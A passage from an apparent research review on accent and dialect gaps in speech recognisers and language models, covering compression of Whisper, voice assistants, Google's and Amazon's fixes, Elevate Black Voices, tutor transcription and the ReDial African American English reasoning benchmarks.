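| Recogniser | Compression | Words added | Share in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | low | 1,353 | 3% |
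| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | medium | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite-Speech, 2B and 8B | high | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49% to 57% |

Whisper-small added 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetitive loops. These decoders apparently rely more on their own previous output when they have less usable sound. But the systems also differ in their training data, so a firm test would require training one recogniser several times and changing only the compression.

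When 30% of the audio was missing, the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates shrank for every system, but the absolute gap does not necessarily shrink with it. If two groups have error rates of 8% and 3% and the missing audio adds 30 points to both, the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.2 while the absolute gap stays at 5 points. Moderate background noise had a less uniform effect. It raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER on Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3% but did not raise it on Canadian accents, so the system with the most even results on clean recordings became much less even in noise.

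### Smaller versions of Whisper

A recogniser that runs on a phone is often a shrunken copy of the one that researchers audited. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, tested whether shrinking affects some groups more than others. They applied three methods to models from the Whisper family:

- **Quantisation** stores each of the model's weights with fewer bits, here 8 or 4 where the original has 16.
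- **Pruning** sets some weights to zero, here half of them.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's transcripts.

Quantisation to 8 bits changed little. Only 7 of 427 comparisons of a group's error rate before and after quantisation showed a statistically significant difference. The effect of quantisation to 4 bits depended on the model's size and the quantisation method. With the HQQ method, the smallest Whisper model's error rate rose for all seven accent groups in Common Voice, by 5 points for Canadians and 13 for Africans. The largest model's error rate rose significantly only for speakers from England, by less than 1 point.

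The smallest model also looped more often on West African accents after the same 4-bit quantization. Ginjala and colleagues counted a transcript as a loop if it repeated five-word phrases more than five times or was over three times as long as the reference. The share of looping transcripts rose from 1.2% to 6.3% for speakers of Yoruba, from 1.5% to 9.2% for speakers of Hausa, and from 4.5% to 30.3% for speakers of Kanuri (from 3 to 20 of 66 recordings). The other 4-bit method, NF4, produced a significant increase for one of the 62 African accents, compared with seven for HQQ. A developer's choice between two methods that save the same amount of memory may therefore affect which speakers get broken transcripts.

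Pruning widened the gaps between groups the most. In Whisper-large-v3, it raised WER on Fair-Speech by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers, and did not change it for white speakers. If each error takes five seconds to fix, as the study assumes, the difference in correction time between Black and Asian speakers rose from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. The gap more than doubles however long each fix takes. With beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts during decoding, the gap grew by 86% instead of 111%.

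The way pruning chooses weights may explain this. The method, Wanda, removes the weights that contribute least when the model processes a small sample of recordings, in this case 128 audiobook clips. Weights that matter mainly for AAE pronunciation could look useless on such a sample. Ginjala and colleagues raise a similar possibility and say that varying the sample would help test it, which should require few resources. Any explanation also has to account for the smallest Whisper model, where pruning reduced the ratio between groups by harming the best-served group even more.

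Distillation reduced the ratio of error rates between the worst-served and best-served groups in 21 of 27 comparisons. But it raised the overall error rate in all 27, so the results became more equal mainly because they got worse.

These figures cover only read speech and one family of models, but they do address the concern about recording quality that Li and colleagues raised about CORAAL. Ethnicity still predicted errors on Fair-Speech in all 34 combinations of model and precision that the researchers checked, after they adjusted for an estimate of background noise. The estimate doesn't capture echo or distortion.

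### Models that answer speech directly

Voice assistants increasingly take in speech and reply in speech, so WER no longer describes the whole service. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) audited two of them, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, on comprehension questions about 120 short sentences. Each sentence came in 24 voices (four accents, three age bands and two genders) and four speaking styles, making 11,520 trials per model.

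| Accent | Correct answers, gpt-realtime-2 | Correct answers, gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The first and last rows differ by 5.7 and 4.8 points. In both cases the ratio of wrong answers is about 1.9, so a Mandarin-accented user of either assistant would get nearly twice as many wrong answers. The ratio between Black and white speakers' WER in 2020 was similar, but the similarity means little because the groups and tasks are different.

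All 24 voices were synthetic, produced by Google's speech generator Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. This let the researchers hold wording and style constant, but it also means that the audit measured responses to one program's version of a Mandarin accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the gap is not a quirk of Google models processing Google voices, because OpenAI's model shows a gap too. The synthetic accents could still be harder to understand than real ones, which would hurt both assistants. People who checked 8% of the recordings mostly agreed on the accents. The researchers also regenerated any recording that a recogniser transcribed badly, which would, if anything, have narrowed the gap. Shamsaie and Modarressi call for a repeat with several speech generators and with recordings of real people.

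They trace such gaps to the encoder, as Ginjala and colleagues do, but by a different route. In the internal numbers of ten open encoders, they found the directions that best distinguish sentences and the directions that best distinguish voices. If the two sets are at right angles, a change of voice leaves the encoder's record of the words undisturbed. They measure the overlap as

Λ = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ) / m

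where the θs are the angles between the two sets and m is the number of directions in each, here 8. A value of 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. The encoders ranged from 0.29 for WavLM to 0.56 for NVIDIA's Parakeet, with Whisper-large-v3 at 0.51. For a simplified linear model, they then prove that

D² ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

D² is the average squared difference in output between two groups, δ is how far apart the groups' voices are, and ρ is how much a system that uses the encoder's numbers relies on the sentence directions. Unless Λ is zero, a system that uses the encoder to understand words will, on average, treat the two groups differently.

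Across the ten encoders, measured differences in output correlated with Λ at 0.93. Shamsaie and Modarressi deny that this is circular, but their proof makes D² proportional to Λ when ρ is 1 and δ is fixed, so a high correlation was close to guaranteed. The accent gap in how well each encoder distinguished sentences is more persuasive, because the proof doesn't cover that gap and it also tended to be larger where Λ was larger.

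Their repair, ORCA, adds a small network on top of an unchanged encoder. It trains three outputs to identify the sentence, the voice and the speaking style, penalises any overlap between their directions, and draws equally on all 24 voices. On WavLM it cut Λ from 0.29 to 0.08. They then attached a simple recogniser and tested it on real accented speech from the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus. WER fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served. The gap shrank from 12.6 points to 8.6 and the ratio from 1.8 to 1.6, with no group worse off. Without the overlap penalty, the gap was 10.4 points, so the penalty accounts for only part of the gain.

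That is a good result for a weak recogniser, whose error rates are far above those of current products. Nobody has shown that ORCA would help the two live assistants, because outsiders cannot modify their encoders. In the test on Whisper, ORCA changed the encoder's numbers but left the transcripts unchanged.

### Answers and scores that depend on accent

Accent can also change the quality of an answer even when the assistant has understood the question. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) gave three speech models the same requests in six accents, produced by voice cloning. Answers to the Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of head-to-head comparisons and lost overall to those for each of the other five accents. The tone hardly varied, and 88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties. The answers differed in helpfulness, which a user would struggle to notice without seeing someone else's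 answer. The helpfulness gap between the best-served and worst-served accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio but only 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni.

*VIBE* (2026) found such effects with recordings of real people, so cloned voices can't be the whole explanation. It tested models on the Speech Accent Archive and L2-Arctic, and the models' rankings by accent bias largely agreed (a correlation of 0.76). On L2-Arctic, accent affected advice most (an average bias score of 8.25) and reviews of job candidates least (1.97). L2-Arctic has only 24 speakers, so individual voices may account for some of the differences between accents.

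*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to accent and gender, but much more sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the options. The difference wasn't large for every model. On one measure of instability, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.18 for language and 0.16 for accent. Accent has less room to affect a model's choice between options than the advice it composes, which may be why this study found less bias than the other two.

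The judgement gap is clearest when the model's task is to grade the speaker. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than Americans and Britons. Everyone had read the same script, so the content of the answers cannot explain the difference. Pace and fluency may still have varied between speakers. A test of spoken English might have reason to score those, but an employer assessing candidates' knowledge has much less reason to.

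Employers already use similar automated scoring. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), Allison Koenecke, who led the 2020 audit, says many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores recorded job interviews. HireVue's chief science officer told Axios that its assessments help ensure employers judge candidates only on what is relevant to the job. A system that scores only the transcript has no access to the accent itself, but its input contains every recognition error, such as "I be in my office" transcribed as "I'll be in my office". A model that scores the audio directly avoids those errors but can mark the candidate down for the accent.

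## What was done to narrow the gaps and how well it worked

If speech recognisers mistranscribe AAE partly because they were trained on too little of it, the obvious fix is to train them on more, but a company like Google has trouble finding it. Huge numbers of people speak their searches, but the recordings are anonymous and nobody has labelled which ones contain AAE. Most public recordings of AAE are long interviews, which sound little like someone asking a phone for directions.

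### Google's dialect classifier

*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* sets out Google's way round this, which has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell AAE from other English, using about 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube as examples of AAE, and 18 hours of mainstream YouTube speech plus Common Voice as examples of everything else.
2. Run it over untranscribed voice searches from southern regions where AAE is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. Keep the recordings that score at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
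3. Have a larger recogniser, the "teacher", transcribe them.
4. Fine-tune the smaller recogniser on the teacher's transcripts.

This yielded 8.4 million recordings, about 1.8% of the untranscribed collection. After fine-tuning, the recogniser made fewer errors on AAE in all three of Google's tests:

| Test | WER, AAE | WER, mainstream | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (AAE from the South) | 6.5% → 6.0% | 5.2% → 5.2% | 25.0% → 15.4% |
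| Second test (70 largest metropolitan areas) | 6.6% → 6.4% | 4.3% → 4.4% | 53.5% → 45.4% |
| Phrases that both groups said | 2.1% → 1.8% | 1.2% → 1.3% | 75.0% → 38.5% |

Google defines disparity as the AAE error rate minus the mainstream rate, divided by the mainstream rate. This equals the ratio gap minus one, so a disparity of 25% means a ratio gap of 1.25.

The headline results are a 7.7% fall in AAE errors and a 38.9% fall in disparity, both from the main test. The second number sounds far more impressive, but both describe the same improvement of half a point. If the mainstream error rate stays fixed, the two percentages are enough to work out the starting gap. With r as the ratio before fine-tuning:

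(r − 1) × (1 − 0.389) = r × (1 − 0.077) − 1

This gives r = 0.389 / 0.312, or about 1.25, which matches the table. The gap was only a fifth of the AAE error rate, so removing a thirteenth of the AAE errors removed nearly two-fifths of the gap. In a 1,000-word transcript, the recognizer went from making 13 more errors for AAE speakers than for mainstream speakers to making 8 more.

In the other two tests, some of the narrowing came from mainstream speakers getting worse results. If their error rate had stayed at 4.3% in the second test, disparity would have fallen by about 9% instead of 15%. On the shared phrases, it would have fallen by a third instead of nearly half. These are changes of a tenth of a point, so rounding matters. But AAE speakers did improve on identical phrases of two or three words, which suggests the recogniser got better at recognising sounds as well as predicting words.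 It now wrote "car" where the old version had written "cough".

Because disparity is a ratio, it can be lower for a model that makes more errors for both groups. Fine-tuning only on the southern recordings reduced disparity to 10.9%, the lowest figure in the study, and Google took this as evidence that well-chosen data is better than more data. But that model's error rates were 6.1% for AAE and 5.5% for mainstream speech, both higher than those of the model trained on all the recordings.

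A bigger weakness is that the classifier also chose the test recordings. Google reports that the classifier found 94.7% of the AAE in a sample of only 100 recordings whose dialect people had labelled. The classifier found 37.1% in another sample of 200 and 30.6% in the full labelled set. AAE that the classifier misses doesn't count towards the AAE error rate and may end up in the mainstream test. Google acknowledges that the method still needs testing on recordings the classifier did not select.

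The paper does not report a launch. Later that year, Heldreth (2023) of Google Research wrote in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that dialect classifiers had helped Google start improving its technology. Some of this work may therefore have reached users, but Heldreth gave no figures.

### Amazon's search for underserved groups

Google knew which speakers it wanted to help, whereas Amazon's researchers began by looking for the customers its voice assistant understood worst. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of finding them.

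The first used geography. The team estimated each device's ZIP code from its location and looked up census figures for the area. For each demographic category, they grouped the ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to it. They then chose a category whose group had especially low recogniser confidence. This group covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes and 0.8% of the population. WER there was 41.7% higher than everywhere else, a ratio of 1.4. The paper does not name the category.

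The second method used a neural network to turn the sound of each person's wake word, the word that activates the assistant, into a list of numbers. A clustering program then used these numbers to sort people into 50 groups of similar-sounding speakers. The team ranked the groups by the recogniser's average confidence and took the bottom 10%. WER for those speakers was 65% higher than for everyone else.

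Dheram and colleagues conclude that voice clustering finds larger gaps that affect more people, although the two figures come from different datasets. It also needs no census data, so it would work in other countries. But they did not analyse who was in the worst-served clusters. They could be speakers of one dialect, young children, or people speaking in noisy kitchens, and each group would need a different fix.

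Human transcribers also had more trouble with the underserved speakers. Amazon had three people transcribe each recording independently. All three transcripts differed for 26.2% of recordings from the worst-served ZIP codes and 16.9% of the others. Recognisers are trained on transcripts like these, so if transcribers find a group's speech unfamiliar, the training data for that group may be worse as well as scarcer. The group's measured error rate is also less certain.

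The team then tried two fixes, but only for the ZIP-code groups. The first added more recordings from the worst-served ZIP codes, transcribed by a teacher model as in Google's method, which raised those ZIP codes' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%. The second gave the recogniser an extra input indicating which of the two groups the speaker belonged to. The later ORCA method instead tries to keep words separate from voices.

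| Recogniser | Gap between groups | Errors, worst-served ZIP codes | Errors, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | | |
| More recordings | 46.2% | 5% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Group as an input | 38.5% | 10% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Both | 40.0% | 9% fewer | 1.6% more |

The gap is again the percentage by which one error rate exceeds the other, so the best result lowered the ratio between them from 1.56 to 1.38. The starting gap was larger than the 41.7% above because the team used a different recogniser in its attempts to narrow the gap. The team published no absolute error rates, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how many percentage points the gap shrank by.

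Using the group as an input adds only a few errors for each person outside the worst-served ZIP codes, but those people make up more than 99% of the population. If their error rate was 10% before the change, they would have between one and two more errors per 1,000 words, while someone in the worst-served ZIP codes would have about 16 fewer. Across the population, the change would add about 13 errors for each one it removed. It can still be fair, because the people who gain were much worse off and each of them gains far more than anyone else loses. But the added errors conflict with the paper's statement that overall accuracy did not suffer, unless the 1.6% increase is noise. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its test set had only two hours of speech from the worst-served group.

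Combining the repairs brought no further gain. Dheram and colleagues think this is because ZIP codes don't reliably predict how people speak. When they trained a program to identify the group from the audio alone, it assigned only 40% of the extra recordings to the worst-served group. The recogniser was therefore learning to link the group label with much speech that sounded like everyone else's.

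The recordings came from a commercial assistant, but the paper does not report that Amazon deployed either repair. The extra input would also require the assistant to use a customer's location when interpreting their speech, which some customers might object to.

### Elevate Black Voices

Both companies relied on recordings of what people had already said to their devices. Many Black users move away from AAE when they talk to voice products, so these recordings rarely contain it in its natural form. Heldreth calls the AAE that classifiers can find in them "insufficient to address the challenge". In September 2023, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university, announced Project Elevate Black Voices to make new recordings.

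In June 2025, Howard University released more than 600 hours of recorded AAE from 32 states. The project's organisers had held events in several cities where local Black panellists discussed technology and Black culture. At the end of each event, the organisers invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. The collection is nearly six times the size of the version of CORAAL that Martin and Tang used.

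Howard owns the dataset and decides who may license it. According to Heldreth, Google funded the project, provided the infrastructure for collecting the recordings and obtained a licence to use them commercially. Howard confirms that Google can use them to improve its products. Apart from Google, only researchers and institutions within historically Black colleges and universities can use the first version for now, which Howard says will help ensure that the data serves the communities it came from.

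That arrangement is unusual. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on making speech and language technology work for AAE speakers and similar groups, 31 of which came from machine learning or language processing. None of those 31 included a community-led audit or let the community define fairness. The review cites Elevate Black Voices as an example of collecting data while leaving control with Black institutions.

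It is not known whether the recordings have reduced anyone's error rate. As of December 2026, neither Howard nor Google appears to have published error rates from before and after training on them. The closest work is a short 2026 report from Howard, *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, in which Akomoize, Aryal and Washington describe testing Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram with a collection of more than 200 hours of AAE speakers answering questions. Washington also co-leads Elevate Black Voices, but it is unclear from the report whether these hours come from the project's 600.

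They report a preliminary finding that several commercial systems make more errors on this speech than on general benchmarks, but they give no error rates. The comparison cannot measure a racial gap because no mainstream speakers answered the same questions. They say that fine-tuning is lowering the word error rate but is still under way.

Google has published this kind of result for another collection, *WAXAL* (2026), which contains 2,340 hours of openly released, transcribed speech in 19 African languages. Fine-tuning on it cut Whisper-large-v3's average WER by up to 58% on speakers who were not in the training data, and the fine-tuned models also worked on three other collections. Gains that large are unlikely for AAE, since Whisper already handles English far better than most African languages. But Elevate Black Voices lacks a similar test on speakers left out of training and on recordings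 from other collections. Howard could run one without giving up control of the data.

### Fine-tuning for one workplace

*It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) examines the smaller problem of a single product with a known set of users. A non-profit in the United States tutors small groups of ninth-graders in maths online, in schools with many low-income students. Whisper transcribes the tutors' speech, and a second program searches the transcripts for "talk moves", such as asking a student to explain their reasoning. Coaches use the results to advise the tutors.

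The researchers compared 12 hours of speech from 18 Black and 16 white tutors, matched for age, gender pronouns, utterance length and background noise. Whisper's WER was 48% for the Black tutors and 39% for the white tutors. It was still higher for the Black tutors (58% versus 52%) on 3,042 pairs of identical phrases with similar noise levels, so background noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

Those errors changed how the tutors' work appeared to their coaches. Ezema and colleagues measured the share of utterances containing a talk move in three ways:

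| Who counted, and from what | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human transcripts | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| The program, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| The program, Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The Black tutors used talk moves more often, and the program detected this when it had accurate transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts, nearly all of their lead disappeared. Whisper's uneven accuracy across groups had skewed the feedback, even though the program that judged the tutors showed no clear bias when it had good transcripts. The lead itself is a little uncertain, because it was statistically significant in the program's count from human transcripts but fell just short of significance in the experts' own count.

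The researchers fine-tuned Whisper on about 16,000 utterances, half from Black tutors and half from white tutors. On separate utterances, the word error rate fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 7, and the ratio of the two error rates fell from about 1.4 to 1.3.

The evidence that the gap narrowed is weaker than those averages suggest. On the researchers' main measure, a version of WER that cannot exceed 100%, the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. The estimated share of words dropped fell from 10.9% to 6.0% for Black tutors and from 8.1% to 4.4% for the comparison group, so the rate for Black tutors stayed about 35% higher. The researchers no longer found a significant difference in dropped words because both rates had fallen.

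The training and test sets contained different utterances but apparently drew on the same pool of tutors, so the model may have learned particular voices and microphones. The same problem could have inflated the gain Li and colleagues got from fine-tuning Whisper on CORAAL. Their fine-tuned model later failed on a film from one of the same towns. The overlap matters here because the tutors are recent graduates who sign up for a year of service, so the recogniser will soon have to transcribe new voices. Testing it on tutors who were absent from the training data would show how much of the gain lasts.

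The talk-move program also improved. Its accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors, so by that measure the disadvantage was gone. But the odds of the program misclassifying an utterance were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, compared with 1.50 times before fine-tuning and 1.31 times with human transcripts. The 1.39 figure narrowly missed statistical significance, and the 1.31 figure was well short of it. Fine-tuning seems to have removed a little more than half of the excess that came from Whisper. The study gives no new count of talk moves, so it is unclear whether the Black tutors' lead reappeared.

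A second repair left Whisper unchanged and trained the talk-move program on Whisper's faulty transcripts as well as the human ones, so that it would handle the errors better. The score rose by only 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for white tutors, so the two ended up almost equal mostly because the program got worse for white tutors.

When Ezema and colleagues wrote, the product still used the original Whisper. They recommend considering the fine-tuned version and, in the meantime, telling coaches that the results are less accurate for Black tutors. The harm is limited because only coaches receive the results and nobody uses them to evaluate staff. An employer that used the same kind of system to decide promotions would penalise Black tutors for the recogniser's mistakes.

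### Speakers who adapt

While companies test fixes, many speakers work around the errors themselves. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-week diary study of 30 African American users of voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke so that devices would understand them. One said it usually worked to "talk real clear" and avoid slang. Two-thirds said having to do this bothered them.

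The researchers chose the participants from 1,865 survey respondents and accepted only those who had experienced errors and blamed them on the way they spoke. People who believe that are more likely than others to try speaking differently, so the figure of 28 in 30 does not describe African Americans in general.

*African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) examined how AAE speakers change their speech for a voice assistant. Participants imagined talking to an assistant, to a friend or relative, and to a stranger. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology made 153 recordings of the same questions. They spoke more slowly to the imagined assistant and varied their pitch less. The reported changes did not include louder speech, although people often describe the way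 they talk to machines as loud and slow.

How much people adjusted their speech did not depend on how often they said they experienced errors, so they may have a fixed way of talking to machines rather than responding to each device's record. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that adults and children in general drew out their utterances when they talked to a smart speaker, so slowing down isn't specific to AAE speakers. But AAE speakers have the particular burden of having to change dialect as well.

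*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed more people about what they do when a device fails. The 215 participants, surveyed between July 2023 and August 2025, came from Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, and included African American, French Creole, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American speakers.

| Response to errors | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 83% |
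| Speak louder * | 73% |
| Slow down * | 71% |
| Change words or phrases * | 60% |
| Change how they speak or switch dialect (Atlanta only) | 58% |
| Stop using the technology | 50% |

\* Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson only

A participant from the Gulf Coast described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Some participants blamed themselves even though they knew the technology had not been designed for people like them. One in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

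The team recruited participants through community centres, universities, a conference of Black engineers and word of mouth, so the sample was not random. It also included no mainstream speakers for comparison. Mainstream speakers repeat themselves to Siri too, so the 83% figure alone is weak evidence about dialect. Since all the participants said they used voice technology regularly, the half who "stop using" it must include many who give up on one task or device and later try again.

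### How adaptation hides a gap

If many AAE speakers change how they speak to use a product and others give up on it, the product's recordings will make it look fairer than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a recogniser gets 8% of words wrong for mainstream speakers, 20% for AAE speakers when they speak naturally, and 10% for AAE speakers when they adapt. The gap is 12 percentage points for natural speech, but it will look closer to 2 if most of the recordings are of adapted speech.

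| AAE speakers | Number | WER in the company's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Speak naturally | 20 | 20% |
| Adapt | 60 | 10% |
| Give up | 20 | no recordings |

If the remaining 80 people talk equally often, their average error rate is 12.5%. The company would measure a gap of 4.5 points and a ratio of 1.6. If everyone had spoken naturally, the gap would have been 12 points and the ratio 2.5. The company's figures would be correct for the speech it received but would leave out the work 60 people did to be understood and the 20 people who left.

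A dialect classifier can make this worse. Someone who has switched out of AAE may get a low AAE score and end up in the mainstream test set. If the recogniser still makes more errors on that person than on other speakers in the set, the mainstream error rate rises and the gap shrinks further. Fine-tuning has a related problem, because the AAE in the training set comes from people who didn't adapt much, or whose adapted speech the classifier still labelled as AAE. A company that uses its own recordings as regression tests could also fail to notice that a new version handles natural AAE less well, and release it.

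Adaptation may help explain why Google's starting ratio was only 1.25 in its main test, compared with about 1.6 for its service in the 2020 audit of interviews. But Google's software had changed in the meantime, and short searches differ from conversation, so adaptation may not account for all, or even most, of the difference.

Repetition, by contrast, can make the measured gap larger. If someone says a misheard command three times, the company may record three failures where a mainstream speaker would have produced one success. The diary and the survey also rely on people's accounts of their own speech, and nobody seems to have measured how much their error rates fall when they change it. Cohn and Mengesha's design would work well for this because the same people ask the same questions in different voices. Running the recordings through current recognisers would show how many errors adaptation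 prevents, and therefore how much of the gap a company's own tests are likely to miss.

### Strength of the evidence

This ranking is based on how well the evidence shows that an intervention narrowed a gap and that the result was not due to chance, a convenient test set or familiar voices.

| Rank | Intervention | Disadvantaged group | Everyone else | Reached a product? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
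| 1 | Google's dialect classifier | WER 6.5% → 6.0% | WER 5.2% → 5.2% | No launch reported | The classifier also chose the test recordings |
| 2 | Amazon, group as an input | 10% fewer errors | 1.6% more errors | No launch reported | Two hours of test speech from an unnamed group |
| 3 | Amazon, more recordings | 5% fewer errors | 1.6% more errors | No launch reported | Same test, smaller gain |
| 4 | Fine-tuning Whisper for tutors | WER 44% → 35% | WER 32% → 28% | Recommended for one already in use | Few tutors, probably in both training and test data |
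| 5 | Speakers changing their own speech | Many say it helps | Not applicable | Already happens with existing products | No measured effect on errors |
| 6 | Elevate Black Voices | No published result | No published result | Google may use the data | No test before and after training |

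## Where dialect gaps arise in language models

A typed question has no accent or microphone noise, but it can still be in AAE, and language models solve fewer problems when it is. Researchers have measured this quality gap fairly well. Its origin is harder to identify because dialect could affect a model at any stage, from how software splits text into pieces to the ratings used to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

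### The same problems in two dialects

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 problems in coding, maths, logic and planning, each in both mainstream English and AAE. The mainstream versions came from seven existing tests, and 13 hired AAE speakers rewrote them without changing any numbers, names or code. The speakers then checked one another's rewrites for naturalness. In one maths problem, "He has applied for help from the school" became "He done ask the school fo' help". Every problem has a known answer, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of a response.

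The tests ran between September and December 2024, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of problems solved in mainstream English, and the second is the percentage solved in AAE.

| Model and prompt | Coding | Maths | Logic | Planning | All | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.8 / 82.5 | 94.7 / 92.3 | 87.8 / 81.5 | 94.2 / 92.5 | 89.2 / 86.6 | 2.6 points |
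| GPT-4o, direct | 79.0 / 76.1 | 93.3 / 93.0 | 81.8 / 76.8 | 78.3 / 31.2 | 83.2 / 71.6 | 11.6 points |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 77.1 / 76.1 | 95.0 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 77.1 | 76.2 / 66.2 | 82.6 / 78.4 | 4.3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 77.1 / 80.6 | 97.0 / 93.0 | 85.1 / 77.6 | 87.9 / 71.7 | 86.5 / 81.0 | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, direct | 72.6 / 65.3 | 76.7 / 89.3 | 70.2 / 63.0 | 39.2 / 11.2 | 66.3 / 59.9 | 6.4 points |
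| Llama-3.1-70B, step by step | 72.3 / 65.3 | 88.0 / 87.0 | 80.9 / 76.8 | 57.9 / 50.0 | 75.9 / 71.1 | 4.9 points |

(The original table seems to have its maths and logic headings swapped, since the totals add up only if the column marked "logic" holds the 300 maths problems. The figures here follow the totals.)

Every model did worse overall in AAE, and the difference was statistically significant for all except Llama-3-8B. With direct prompting, average accuracy across the models was 59.7% in mainstream English and 52.9% in AAE, a gap of 6.8 points. The error rate was about 1.2 times as high in AAE.

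About four-fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap comes from planning, where it scored 78.3% in mainstream English and 31.2% in AAE. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step, its AAE planning score more than doubled, while its mainstream score hardly moved. GPT-4o probably worked through the mainstream problems without being told to but often answered the AAE ones straight away. Llama-3.1-70B may have done the reverse in maths, where it scored 12.6 points higher in AAE with direct prompting but lost that advantage with step-by-step prompting. If so, some of the largest differences reflect how a model approached a problem rather than whether it could process the dialect, though a wrong answer would be just as bad for the user.

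Some errors did come from the wording. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark instead of an instruction about what to name the function. Code with the wrong function name fails an automatic test even if it would otherwise work. This may partly explain why Microsoft's Phi-3-Small dropped from 61.5% to 25.2% on coding.

### A re-run with newer models

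Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a modified version of ReDial on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With step-by-step prompting, six of them scored as follows, again with mainstream English first:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Logic | Planning | All | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6 / 90.4 | 94.0 / 92.0 | 80.4 / 76.8 | 96.4 / 92.9 | 91.1 / 88.0 | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 93.0 / 90.4 | 92.7 / 90.0 | 77.1 / 69.9 | 97.8 / 96.4 | 90.1 / 86.7 | 3.4 points |
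| Qwen-3, larger model | 95.2 / 93.6 | 96.0 / 92.3 | 79.3 / 73.2 | 98.7 / 92.4 | 92.3 / 87.9 | 4.4 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.7 / 80.5 | 92.7 / 89.0 | 66.0 / 66.9 | 24.4 / 24.0 | 66.7 / 65.1 | 1.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.2 / 81.2 | 91.3 / 89.3 | 74.3 / 69.9 | 48.0 / 36.9 | 73.7 / 69.3 | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 / 55.9 | 88.3 / 77.0 | 63.5 / 63.8 | 9.8 / 4.0 | 55.9 / 50.2 | 5.7 points |

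All eight models again did worse in AAE overall, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. GPT-5.5's gap of 3.1 points doesn't show progress over GPT-4o's 4.3, because the two studies used different tests. Yang rebuilt the problems from their original sources, corrected mistakes, removed duplicates and turned the set into multiple-choice questions. The planning problems now required an answer in seconds, which made them much harder. The overall scores were also calculated differently, since Lin and colleagues counted every problem equally and Yang took a plain average of the four tasks.

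Both studies tested Llama-3.1-70B, so comparing its results isolates the effect of changing the test. With direct prompting, its gap was 6.4 points on the original test and 2.9 on the modified one, where the prompt asked for no reasoning. With step-by-step prompting, its overall gap barely changed, but its coding gap fell from 7 points to zero. Changing the test can therefore shift a gap by more than the 1.2 points that separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.5.

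The comparison could also start from OpenAI's o1-preview, which already had a gap of 2.6 points in 2024. GPT-4o and o1-preview both made about 1.24 times as many errors in AAE as in Standard English, and GPT-5.5 made 1.35 times as many. So a gap clearly remained in 2026, but these figures don't show whether it had shrunk. Running GPT-5.5 on the original ReDial would be an easy way to find out.

### Tokens

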